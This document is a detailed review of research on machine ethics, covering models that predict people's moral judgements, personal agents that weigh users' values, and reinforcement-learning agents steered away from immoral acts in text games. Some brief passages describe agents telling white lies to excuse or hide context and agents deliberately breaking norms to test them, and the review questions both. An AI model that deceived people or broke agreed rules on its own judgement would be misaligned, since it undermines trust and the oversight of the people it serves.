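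In one study, 101 people, most of them French or Spanish, chose "blame", "neutral" or "support" as their response to what somebody else had done. Each person judged 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 17 judgements. These answers don't translate exactly into permissibility. Someone may answer "neutral" because she thinks the act is permissible but not admirable, or because she can't decide.

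COMETH works in three stages. In the first, a language model reduces each scenario to its main action, so that "injects lethal drugs" and "performs euthanasia" can be grouped together. Another program then sorts the scenarios into six groups. The best result scored 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended groups. Sorting the original texts without the language model scored higher, at 0.976. Morlat and colleagues attribute this to the uniform wording of their scenarios and expect the language model to help more with messier descriptions.

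In the second stage, COMETH divides the scenarios for each action into "moral contexts". A moral context here is a set of scenarios that people judged in a similar way, and has little to do with a physical setting such as a deli. The program takes the scenarios one at a time. It compares the judgements of a new scenario, P, with the average judgements of each existing context, Q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

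D(P‖Q) = Σ P(r) · log(P(r) / Q(r))

Here *r* stands for each of the three judgements in turn, and D is zero when the two sets of percentages are identical. The scenario joins the closest context if their divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. The program merges any two contexts that become nearly the same.

In the paper's running example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night.

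| | Blame | Neutral | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| This scenario | 17.6% | 23.5% | 58.8% |
| Average of its context | 8.1% | 33.2% | 58.7% |

The divergence is about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.12, so the scenario fits the context. But this threshold is quite strict with so few judgements per scenario. By a standard approximation, chance alone would push about one in eight scenarios that belong to the context above it. Morlat and colleagues tuned the threshold on artificial samples of 1,000 judgements each, where chance matters much less.

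This sorting depends on human verdicts, which a new scenario doesn't have. In the third stage, a language model therefore uses non-moral terms to list five short features shared by the scenarios in each context, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". It then marks each feature as present (1) or absent (0) in every scenario, and the program learns how strongly each feature indicates each context.

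Based on its features, the farmer's scenario gets scores of 1.020, 0.437, −0.273, 0.740 and −1.685 for the five contexts. These scores convert to probabilities of about 38% for the first context and 28% for the fourth. The program chooses the first and predicts the most common judgement in that context, "support". The learned weights also provide some explanation of the predictions. In the euthanasia scenarios, for example, a mention of explicit consent raises the score of a context that people support.

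### Does COMETH double the agreement?

Morlat and colleagues measure success by the alignment rate, the share of scenarios in which the predicted judgement is the one that most participants chose:

alignment rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

N is the number of scenarios, ŷᵢ is the prediction for scenario *i*, and yᵢ is the participants' most common judgement. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. COMETH scored about 60% on average, compared with about 30% for three language models that judged the scenarios directly.

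The detailed results make the improvement look smaller. On average, the language models' scores in the appendix come to about 44%. The figure of 30% seems to come from subtracting the cases in which a model failed to give one of the three permitted answers. One of the models, Llama with 8 billion parameters, failed in about a third of cases. Qwen, the largest of the three with 80 billion, never failed, which makes it the fairest comparison. These are its averages over the different prompts:

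| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| All six | 45% | 59% |

COMETH raises Qwen's overall agreement with the participants by about 14 points. Qwen does better without COMETH on both kinds of lying and on protest. The overall gain comes from the other three actions, especially euthanasia, where Qwen alone nearly always disagreed with the participants. Other studies have tested stronger language models than these on moral judgements.

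COMETH makes most of its errors when it assigns a scenario to a context. If it were always given the right context, it would match the most common judgement in 78% to 98% of scenarios, depending on the action. The features it uses to identify the context are sometimes unreliable. One scenario says only that a father steals food to feed his starving children, but the language model marked it as involving theft from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria. The researchers also tested COMETH on scenarios they had left out when it learned the weights, but the language model had apparently already processed those scenarios when it wrote the features, which would make the test somewhat easier.

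K-means, a standard clustering method, usually produced fewer contexts than Morlat and colleagues' method, and they matched the participants' judgements about as well. The researchers prefer their own method because K-means often groups an act that 40% of people condemn with one that 80% condemn, and that difference matters to a user who wants to know how controversial an act is. The alignment rate doesn't reflect the difference because it counts only the most common judgement. For example, the farmer's scenario counts as "support" although seven of about 17 people didn't support him. The researchers say a better system would report its uncertainty or decline to answer.

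COMETH's 60% and SEP-Table's 79% are not comparable. COMETH predicts a group's most common choice out of three from a written description, while SEP-Table predicts one person's choice out of two from that person's own ratings.

### A rule that neither model has seen

Suppose a designer wants to use either model for the rule about vehicles in the park. Neither can judge the ambulance straight away.

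To build a SEP-net for the park rule, a designer would first have to decide which evaluations matter. The questions about the first and last person in line make no sense in a park, so the designer would have to replace them, perhaps with questions about children on the grass or about quiet. Universalization would carry over easily, since the designer could ask whether it would be bad if every ambulance crew with a patient in the park drove in. A new survey would then have to collect ratings and verdicts for each reason to enter. A network that used the ratings without looking up the reason could at least be applied to an unlisted case, such as a fire engine, but Awad and colleagues didn't test such a version.

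COMETH would need new judgements too, because it builds separate contexts for each action and has none for driving into a park. The designer would have less to decide in advance, since a language model generates the features. Once the survey was complete, COMETH could group a fire engine with the ambulance, given a description of the fire engine, if they shared features such as "emergency" and "flashing lights". It might also put a film crew in that group because its vans had flashing lights. A SEP-net should be less prone to this mistake because it uses estimates of how the vans would affect other people in the park, though somebody would have to supply those estimates.

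COMETH is better suited to new descriptions of familiar actions, while SEP-nets are more useful for deciding what to ask in a survey about a new rule. Neither paper tests its model on a rule left out of the training data, which would be the most direct way to measure how much of people's flexibility about rules the model captures.

### Predicting acceptance and justifying it

Even a model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly would predict only what people accept, and people sometimes accept things that are wrong. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2022 version of their paper. They call their work descriptive ethics, which studies what people think is right or wrong, rather than normative ethics, which studies what is actually right or wrong.

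The difference between predicting people's moral judgments and judging correctly matters most when the rule itself is unjust. In 1955, Rosa Parks broke the seating rules on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Most white passengers surveyed at the time would probably have called her act unacceptable. A model fitted to their answers could have predicted them very accurately while wrongly labeling her act impermissible.

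Even in a fair deli, predicting how many people would accept an exception doesn't settle whether it is permissible. If 56% of people would let a customer cut the line for tap water, a designer still has to decide how many people must agree, and whether the people who wait should have more say than the person who cuts. COMETH uses the most common judgement. SEP-Table predicts each person's verdict separately, which doesn't help a cashier who has to give one answer to the whole line.

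Awad and colleagues defend such models by saying that they aim to describe one way people reason about exceptions, so that AI systems might do the same, and don't claim to have the only solution. A machine that treats every rule as absolute will bar the ambulance whichever moral theory is correct, so it needs some way to recognise exceptions. People recognise them well enough in ordinary life to be worth studying. A machine that works alongside people also has to predict when they will think a rule has been broken unfairly, whether or not they are right.

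This defence works better for the questions in a SEP-net than for the estimates that answer them. A designer could keep the questions about who gains, who loses and what would happen if everyone did the same, but apply a different standard to the estimates, such as one that gives extra weight to urgent need. The program would then be flexible without copying people's verdicts. But people also supply the estimates. White passengers in Montgomery could have answered that everyone would be worse off if all black passengers kept their seats, because they didn't include black passengers in "everyone".

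## How do personal agents weigh their user's values against other people's?

An app that shares its user's location also reveals where her companions are, so its designer has to decide whose wishes count and by how much. Researchers have built personal agents that face such choices and tested them in agent-based simulations, where many software agents interact by set rules and the researchers measure the results.

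*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for building these agents. It argues that compliance with norms is too weak a standard, because an act can break no norm and still be unfair to someone. Its idea of fairness comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose maximin principle favours the arrangement in which the worst-off person fares best. A utilitarian, by contrast, could accept a heavy loss for one person in return for enough small gains to others.

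### Frank meets his uncle

Frank, a student, uses an Elessar app called Gimli to tell friends and family where he is. He has promised his mother, Grace, that he will share his location when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who guards his privacy and prohibits Frank from sharing Harold's location publicly. Frank is Gimli's primary user, and Harold is a stakeholder.

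Gimli combines three models. The world model describes the context (the place, the companions and what they are doing) and the available actions, such as sharing with everyone or only with particular people. The social model contains the norms (here, Frank's commitment and Harold's prohibition) and the sanctions for breaking them. The user model contains the goals and values of Frank and his companions, including which values they prefer in each context. At a maths competition, for example, Frank prefers pleasure and recognition to privacy, so he would like everyone to know he is there.

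Gimli estimates how well an act serves each value partly from how far the act complies with norms and what sanctions it would attract. A large enough gain elsewhere can therefore justify violating a norm. Alcaraz rejects this kind of trade-off for norms, but not for values.

### Total loss and largest loss

To choose an action, Gimli uses VIKOR, an established method for comparing options on several criteria at once. For each value of each person, let f(a) measure how well option *a* serves that value, let f* be the best figure that any option achieves, and let f⁻ be the worst. The loss from option *a* is

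loss = w · (f* − f(a)) / (f* − f⁻)

where w is the weight that the person gives to the value. The best option for a value costs nothing and the worst costs the full weight. If every option serves the value equally well, the loss is zero.

Gimli adds up all the losses from an option to get S, the total loss, and takes the largest of them as R. It then combines the two:

Q(a) = k · (S(a) − S*) / (S⁻ − S*) + (1 − k) · (R(a) − R*) / (R⁻ − R*)

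S* and R* are the lowest S and R among the options, and S⁻ and R⁻ are the highest. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much the total counts relative to the largest single loss. The option with the lowest Q is the best compromise.

In Times Square, Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and his other values 1 each. Frank gives pleasure and recognition 2 each, and privacy and security 1 each. The table below shows the losses with k = 0.5, omitting the values that all three options serve equally well.

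| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

For Grace, Q is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.17. Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but that includes a loss of 4 for Harold's privacy, so Gimli tells only Grace, which satisfies both norms.

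Gimli chooses the option with the lowest Q if that Q is at least a threshold, h, below the next lowest, or if the same option also has the lowest S and R. Otherwise, it may choose any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. Sharing with Grace has the lowest Q but not the lowest S, so Gimli is guaranteed to choose it only if h is no more than about 0.33.

Someone must also choose k. A strict follower of maximin would set it to 0 and ignore the total. If k were 1, only the total would count and Gimli would share with everyone. In this example, the verdict changes when k passes 0.75.

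R probably does not measure what Rawls cared about, which was how people fare overall. R records one person's loss on one value, and adding up each person's losses gives a different answer here. If Gimli tells only Grace, Frank loses 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and Harold loses nothing. If it tells everyone, Harold loses 4 and Frank 0.5. Telling everyone therefore makes the largest loss to any one person smaller, and it also has the lowest total loss. A version of the method that compared people instead of single values would have Gimli tell everyone Harold's location. That seems wrong mainly because Harold has forbidden it, and the method represents his prohibition only as a low score for privacy.

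The verdict also depends on the option of sharing with common friends, even though it has the worst score. If the app did not offer it, the other two options would tie at 0.50, because the formula would stretch the gap between them in S to a full point, however small, and do the same for R.

The weights also let people gain influence over other people's apps by exaggerating their concerns. If Harold gave privacy a weight of 1, like his other values, sharing with everyone would easily score highest. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest studying sanctions or a software equivalent of guilt as remedies.

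### A town of 580 phones

To test Elessar, the researchers surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students described their attitudes to privacy and chose who they would share their location with in eight situations, including studying in a library, sitting out a hurricane and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. The researchers then created a society of 580 agents, ten with each student's preferences. At every step, each agent moved to a random place and shared its location with everyone, friends, companions or no one.

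Simulations compared Elessar with three other strategies. One follows only the primary user's preferences, which is how Ajmeri and colleagues say location sharing works on social networks. A conservative strategy picks the most restrictive of the policies that suit the people involved, and a majority strategy picks the most common one. Each simulation was run three times, for 2,000 steps each time. The fairness score is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period.

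| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst individual experience | Best individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 3.071 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 3.013 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | −1.554 | 3.069 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 3.075 | 0.241 |

Elessar's mean was only about 2% higher than majority choice's, but its worst individual experience was half as bad as the best rival's. The fairness scores add little because the best experiences were almost identical and the gap mostly reflects the worst ones.

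The conservative strategy scored lowest on both the mean and the worst experience. Keeping a location private harms people who need others to find them. For example, one student in the survey wanted to share their location with everyone during a hurricane, mainly for security.

The researchers also simulated three societies, in which most users were cautious about privacy, decided case by case, or were casual about it. Elessar produced the best worst-case experience in all three, but majority choice produced a slightly higher mean in the casual society (1.387 against 1.383). (The paper's closing discussion attributes this result to the cautious society, but its results table shows it in the casual one.) When most people don't mind sharing, fairness to the few who object may make the experience somewhat worse for the rest.

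### What a simulated society can show

The simulation shows that Elessar's formula spreads losses more evenly than three simple rules if people's interests are as the researchers describe them, but it cannot test that description. The researchers preset how much utility each user gets from each policy. For instance, one user gets 1 unit of privacy if his phone tells nobody that he is at a conference with co-workers, and half a unit if it tells only his companions, but nobody measured whether he would feel half as good about the second outcome.

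The measures also resemble what VIKOR optimises. It is designed to keep both the total loss and the largest loss low, and the researchers scored it on the mean and the worst experience. None of the three methods they compared it with is designed to limit the largest loss. A fairer comparison would include another method that protects whoever does worst, such as one that adds up each person's losses and then minimises the largest total.

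Statistical tests do not remove these problems. The differences in fairness and worst experience were significant at the 1% level, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in how the agents moved. But the 580 agents represent the views of 58 students, and a longer simulation could make even a trivial difference significant without involving more people.

Most importantly, no real user experienced the agents' decisions. Frank might be annoyed that his phone doesn't share his trip, or he might not notice. Harold might have been happy to appear if Frank had asked him. Ajmeri and colleagues mention the limits of simulation as a threat to their conclusions and respond that they used real survey data, immersive scenarios and several kinds of society. This makes the inputs more realistic but doesn't test how users would react to the decisions. Even the survey answers, which are about imagined places,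 can differ from what people want when they get there.

Simulations are still useful for finding out what would happen if everyone's phone followed a rule, which would be hard to test in a real town. They can also reveal results the designer did not expect, such as the poor performance of the conservative strategy.

### Explaining why the phone rang

Gimli takes Harold's interests into account but gives him no explanation. An earlier system, Poros, lets agents explain themselves. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tests Poros with phones that either ring or stay silent, like Alice's. When a phone breaks a norm by ringing in a meeting, its agent reveals who called and how urgent the call was. The agents of the people nearby then work out what they would have done in the same context. If they would have let the phone ring too,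 they do not penalise the violation.

This exchange can also refine the norm without anyone having to list the exceptions in advance. After enough urgent calls, agents may learn to ignore only non-urgent calls in meetings.

The simulated agents moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. The researchers compared three types:

- Fixed agents follow a given list of norms, such as "ignore calls in a library" and "answer urgent calls", and toss a coin when two norms conflict.
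- Sanctioning agents start in the same way but learn from the approval and disapproval they receive.
- Poros agents also learn, and they reveal and consider the context.

All agents weighed the interests of the caller, the phone's owner and the neighbours equally. Cohesion is the share of agents that think the actions they observe comply with the norms. The results below are for a society of 1,000 agents with dense social networks, after learning.

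| Agents | Experience per call | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Sanctioning | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| Poros | 2.19 | 83.2% |

Results in smaller and sparser societies were similar. But the experience scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated the neighbours' payoffs differently for Poros. Suppose Alice's phone rings in a meeting with an urgent call from her father. Alice and her father each get a payoff of 1. In the other two societies, a neighbour gets −1 because of the noise. In Poros, a neighbour who would also have answered gets +1. If the three payoffs are added, the total is 1 in the other two societies and 3 in Poros.

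People probably mind a noise less when they know the reason for it, but this assumption is built into the simulation, so the results are not evidence for it. Cohesion is a better measure of what Poros achieves, though the agents still believe every explanation they receive.

Ajmeri and colleagues also varied how much weight agents gave to other people's payoffs. Cohesion among Poros agents was 48.4% in a "considerate" society, where agents gave their neighbours' payoffs more weight than their own, and 82.0% in a "selfish" society, where they gave their own payoffs a very large weight. The considerate agents silenced calls that they should have answered, which also let down the callers. The selfish agents answered nearly every call, which usually suited the caller as well. An agent can therefore serve other people badly if it gives too much weight to the people nearby and too little to absent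 people such as the caller.

Poros agents always reveal the context of a violation, which could invade someone's privacy. For example, Alice's colleagues would learn about her father's illness. The researchers leave selective disclosure for later work. They also consider letting agents tell white lies, such as saying that a user's son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. But explanations help only if people can trust them, and agents that lied to protect privacy could also lie to excuse a violation.

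### Leaving out the eczema

In a later system, Exanna, agents choose which reasons to reveal. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) gives the example of Bella, who comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic because she thinks the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, as Bella does, so Bella can tell her that there is no risk of infection and leave out the eczema.

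An Exanna agent learns if-then rules from experience, such as "if there is no risk, I prefer not to wear a mask and I am with a colleague, then no mask". To explain an action, it starts from the relevant rules and deletes any private fact that is unrelated to its own values or the observer's. The observer adds the remaining facts to its beliefs and accepts the explanation if it would have acted the same way. Acceptance brings a reward, and rejection brings a penalty that is larger between relatives than strangers.

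The simulation had 200 agents. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom, which here meant following their own preference about masks. Tzeng and colleagues compared Exanna with one society whose agents shared all their information and another whose agents shared the whole rule behind an action. They ran each simulation ten times for 30,000 steps.

| | Share everything | Share the rule | Exanna |
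|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Experience (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | about 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The rise in acceptance is small. In a second test, each agent gave its main value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Acceptance rose from about 61% with full sharing to 63% with Exanna, but Tzeng and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. The privacy result follows partly from the test's design, since agents that share everything cannot keep anything private.

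It is also unclear how much of the better experience comes from better explanations. At first, Exanna agents received more disapproval than the others. Some agents that valued freedom then began to wear masks against their own preference. Their payoff fell slightly, from 0.96 with full sharing to 0.94, while the feedback that agents received improved in both groups. In the office, over 90% of Exanna agents adopted the rule that someone who prefers no mask should still wear one among colleagues. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from agents that wore a mask instead of justifying why they didn't. That could be a good outcome in a pandemic, but it provides little evidence on whether value-based explanations persuade anyone.

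The rule for deleting facts can also remove important ones. In one of Tzeng and colleagues' examples, an agent that values freedom leaves the risk of infection out of its explanation to another such agent, because neither cares about health. But that risk matters a great deal to the people they will meet next. Perhaps a good justification should include facts that matter to anyone the act affects, even if the listener would not think to ask about them.

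Exanna agents can also see which values other agents hold. A phone would have to ask about these values or infer them, and a wrong guess could lead it to reveal the eczema and conceal the risk.

### An agent without value preferences

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object to basing an agent's ethics on preferences or existing behaviour, because neither establishes what people ought to do. Their system, RAWL·E, therefore uses Rawls's principle instead of value preferences.

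A RAWL·E agent learns by trial and error from rewards. After each act, it compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after, and adjusts its own reward:

r′ = r + F

Here r is the ordinary reward. F is positive if the group's lowest well-being rises, zero if it stays the same and negative if it falls. In the experiments, F was 0.4 when the agent raised the lowest well-being and −0.4 when it could have done so but did something else.

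Four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. Suppose one of them is healthy, has a berry and could help the worst-off agent by throwing it. An ordinary agent gets 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing. The researchers lowered its base reward for eating from 1.0 to 0.8 so that it would not receive more reward overall than an ordinary agent. The immediate rewards therefore favour sharing, though later rewards matter too.

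In one scenario, each agent could harvest only its own plot, and some plots had more berries than others. Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its health and its berries. Averages over 2,000 test runs were as follows.

| | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
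| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The agents learned norms such as throwing a berry when their own health is high and a neighbour's well-being is low. Protecting the worst off did not reduce the group's total, which rose along with the minimum. The gains in berries eaten, both in total and by the agent that ate least, were not statistically significant.

RAWL·E, like Elessar, did well on a measure close to the one it optimises. The ordinary agents received some reward for sharing berries but none for anyone's well-being. The comparison therefore shows that rewarding agents for helping the worst off makes them do so more. It doesn't show that maximin works better than another moral principle, such as maximising total well-being, because Woodgate and colleagues did not test one.

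RAWL·E can ignore what its agents value because they all need berries to survive, which gives it a common scale for finding the worst-off agent. Frank and Harold have no such scale, so deciding which of them is worse off after Gimli shares their location requires information about how much Frank cares about recognition and how much Harold cares about privacy. Maximin gives priority to the worst-off person, but applying it requires a measure of well-being, which for most everyday decisions depends on people's values.

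The designers also still have to choose the principle. Woodgate and colleagues accept that moral theories conflict and recommend using several of them. They acknowledge that adding F to the ordinary reward puts moral and practical aims on one scale, as AJAR does. They suggest adding explicit limits on unethical outcomes.

### Changing the norms or the values

Gimli, Poros and Exanna all deal with conflicts between norms and values as they arise. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose to study how a whole group could reduce these conflicts. A group of people and their software agents is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so an agent can usually follow the norms and serve its user's values at the same time. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

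Several things can disturb an equilibrium. Members may have different values, or discover what they value only when they have to act. A norm can outlive its purpose, as when a vaccination requirement remains after a pandemic has ended. The misalignment may also affect only a few people, such as a lung patient whose colleagues do not wear masks.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe two remedies: norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules, and value reflection, in which individuals reconsider how they rank their values or discover a preference they had not noticed. An agent could start this process when it repeatedly fails to find an action that satisfies both the norms and its user's values. It would consult the user "when necessary", but the proposal does not specify when that is. If an agent revised its record of Frank's values without asking him, the conflict could disappear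 from its records while he still minded as much as before.

Under the proposal, a single norm violation may be an accident, but a pattern of justified violations suggests that the norm needs an exception. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that agents could deliberately test a norm by committing low-risk violations that promote a value and explaining why. If phones keep ringing in meetings for family emergencies and nobody objects to the explanations, the organisation could change the rule. People lose trust in norms that change too slowly, but struggle to coordinate when norms change too quickly.

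One proposal for detecting misalignment is to look beyond compliance rates and distinguish people who accept a norm from people who fear the penalty for breaking it. In Exanna, freedom-loving agents wore masks more often after others disapproved, but their values stayed the same, so counting masks alone would have overstated the agreement between norms and values.

Even a real equilibrium could be unfair. If most people in an office dislike masks and the office drops its mask rule, its norms match most members' values, but the lung patient is worse off. Ajmeri and colleagues say that group measures should consider minority values, but they do not say how much weight these should get. One patient's needs would barely affect an average over the whole office, but they could decide the rule for everyone under a maximin measure, which judges a rule by how the worst-off person fares.

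## What changes when the agent must act on its moral judgement?

An agent that acts on its moral judgement must choose one move after another, in a situation that its earlier moves have changed, whereas a program that only returns verdicts can leave those choices to a person. Whether the agent should stop to rescue someone depends on how long the rescue will take, what it has already agreed to do, and who will suffer if it abandons its task. Researchers have tried lowering the value of immoral moves, removing impermissible moves from the agent's options, and letting the agent rewrite its plan as it goes along.

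### A conscience for text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test built from 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rating the severity of morally significant acts from 1 to 3. The games often reward bad behaviour. When expert players wrote out the quickest route through each game, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

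The agent learns by trial and error to estimate Q(c, a), the total future score it can expect if it takes action *a* in context *c*, and it favours actions with high values. The method called policy shaping subtracts a penalty from this value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is a classifier's immorality score for the action and τ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty, γ, to 10, which in effect bans the action. Suppose stealing a lamp has a learned value of 6 and buying it has a value of 2. If the theft's immorality score exceeds τ, its value falls to −4, so the agent buys the lamp.

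The context *c* appears in Q but not in f. The classifier is a language model trained on short everyday scenarios. It receives only the action, written as a sentence such as "I take the lamp," so it returns the same score whether the lamp belongs to the player or to a shopkeeper. "I drive into the park" would also get the same score with or without a patient by the pond. The formula has no term for the user's values either, so the agent would behave the same way for every user.

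The table shows average results. Immorality is the total severity of the immoral acts in one episode of play.

| Player | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Agent trained only on the game's score | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Policy shaping with the classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Policy shaping with the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the classifier, immorality fell by 39% and progress hardly changed. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but its tables do not support that figure.) Two of the 25 games account for about half of the reduction. The near-perfect result with the students' labels shows that the classifier was the main weakness. It got only 63% of a set of hard moral questions right.

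The lack of a trade-off is less impressive than it looks. No agent completed even 4% of the average game, so they probably met few puzzles that require a bad act. The experts, who finished every game, committed many more bad acts. The labels also count any act with a bad aspect as immoral, even if something else justifies it. The test therefore measures how well an agent avoids acts that are usually wrong, which is not quite the same as acting permissibly.

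Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral act. This worked less well than policy shaping. With the students' labels, immorality fell only to 1.26. But a penalty applied after the act can account for its consequences, which a description such as "I pull the lever" does not reveal.

### Letting the classifier read the scene

Later classifiers also read the description of the situation. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for wrongs such as killing and deception. They first trained agents purely to score points. When the agents played, a classifier for one kind of wrong read the scene and the available actions, and the program mixed its advice with the agent's own preferences:

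π(a) = (1 − α) · P_game(a) + α · P_moral(a)

Each P gives the probability of choosing each available action. The agent's choice depends only on the game at α = 0 and only on the classifier at α = 1. In the table, 100 violations is the random agent's average, and the mixed agents' results are averaged over classifiers for different types of wrongdoing.

| Agent | Share of available points | All violations |
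|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained only on the game's score | 29.7% | 162 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Trained with moral penalties | 27.7% | 106 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than training with penalties does. However, the difference in total violations is small, and the agent trained with penalties kept nearly all of its points, while the mixed agent at α = 0.5 lost about half. The mixed agent does better on the wrong it targets. For example, its score for physical harm was 85, compared with 113 for the agent trained with penalties.

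The main advantage of mixing is that a designer can change the target or the strength without retraining the agent, so in principle each user could have different settings. But when Mujtaba and colleagues targeted two wrongs together, they weighted both equally and left context-dependent priorities for later work. They also used mixing to increase violations by agents trained with moral penalties.

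Steering an agent away from one wrong can push it towards another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. An agent also needs some aim besides avoiding wrongs. *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text* (Lubbers, 2023), a small bachelor's project, found that agents which considered only moral scores got stuck in loops in one of the Jiminy Cricket games.

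### Learning reasons from corrections

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that learns reasons, since a number subtracted from an action's value does not record why the action is wrong. In the paper's example, a robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot may also push someone in if it walks into them on the bridge.

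The robot starts without any moral rules. A "moral judge", who can be a person or a program, watches it and objects when it does something wrong. The objection names the duty that the robot should have fulfilled and the reason for it, such as "you should have rescued her, because she was drowning." The robot stores this as a default rule, which holds unless a higher-ranked rule defeats it. It might learn two:

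- someone is drowning → rescue them
- someone is on the bridge → do not push them off

The rules and their ranking make up the robot's "reason theory", which uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty. At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It finds the rules whose reasons are present.
2. It checks whether any next move is compatible with all the resulting duties.
3. If no move is, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if it has not learned a ranking.
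4. It removes every move that conflicts with the chosen duties, and takes whichever remaining move best serves the delivery.

Suppose a robot must move down onto a bridge to rescue someone who is drowning, but another person is blocking the bridge. The robot has a duty to rescue and a duty not to push anyone, and the second forbids that move. It has no ranking of the two rules and happens to pick the duty not to push. It can still move left, right or up, stay where it is, or try to pull someone out of the water next to it. It stays where it is, and the judge objects that it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot already has that rule, so it only needs to rank it above the duty not to push. The next time this happens, it will cross the bridge and risk pushing the other person in.

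A single correction therefore settles every later conflict between these two reasons. This makes the robot predictable, but a ranking cannot add up reasons the way a model with weighted reasons can. The robot prioritizes the rescue whether there are one or three people on the bridge, and whether or not the drowning person can still be reached in time. Dargasz (2025) built a prototype of the robot for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, and acknowledges that the chances of harm and of a successful rescue can affect people's intuitions about the case.

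### Duties that take more than one move

In the prototype, Dargasz treats a duty to avoid something differently from a duty to achieve something. The duty not to push anyone usually leaves several moves open, so a filter that blocks dangerous moves is enough. A rescue takes a series of moves, so the robot hands control to a separate neural network trained to get people out of the water quickly.

A filter that blocks bad moves cannot enforce every duty. Dargasz imagines people who have fallen into the water and cannot climb out, but who will not drown. The robot ought to help them eventually, but it could keep delivering packages first. No single delivery makes the rescue impossible, so the filter has no move to block, and the people could stay in the water forever.

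The rescue network always selects exactly one move, and the robot treats any other move as a failure to attempt the rescue. If the selected move would push someone off the bridge, the robot registers a conflict between its duties, even if waiting a moment would have let it save one person without endangering the other. In the tests, Dargasz also hid how long each drowning person had left, so the robot could not tell whether it had time to wait.

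The judge in these tests was a program that already contained both rules and ranked rescue first. The robot learned to recognise the two reasons from the judge's feedback and acted in line with the duties it inferred. This shows that the robot can recover a theory somebody has already written down, but not that corrections from people would produce a good theory. People may contradict one another, and Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for later work.

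The judge also could not distinguish a missed duty from an inefficient attempt to fulfil it. Its standard was the shortest route to whoever had fallen in first. If the robot recognised the duty but took another route, the judge still flagged a fault, but this did not change the robot's behaviour. A person could therefore not use this kind of feedback to teach the robot to rescue people more efficiently.

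### The case against moral points

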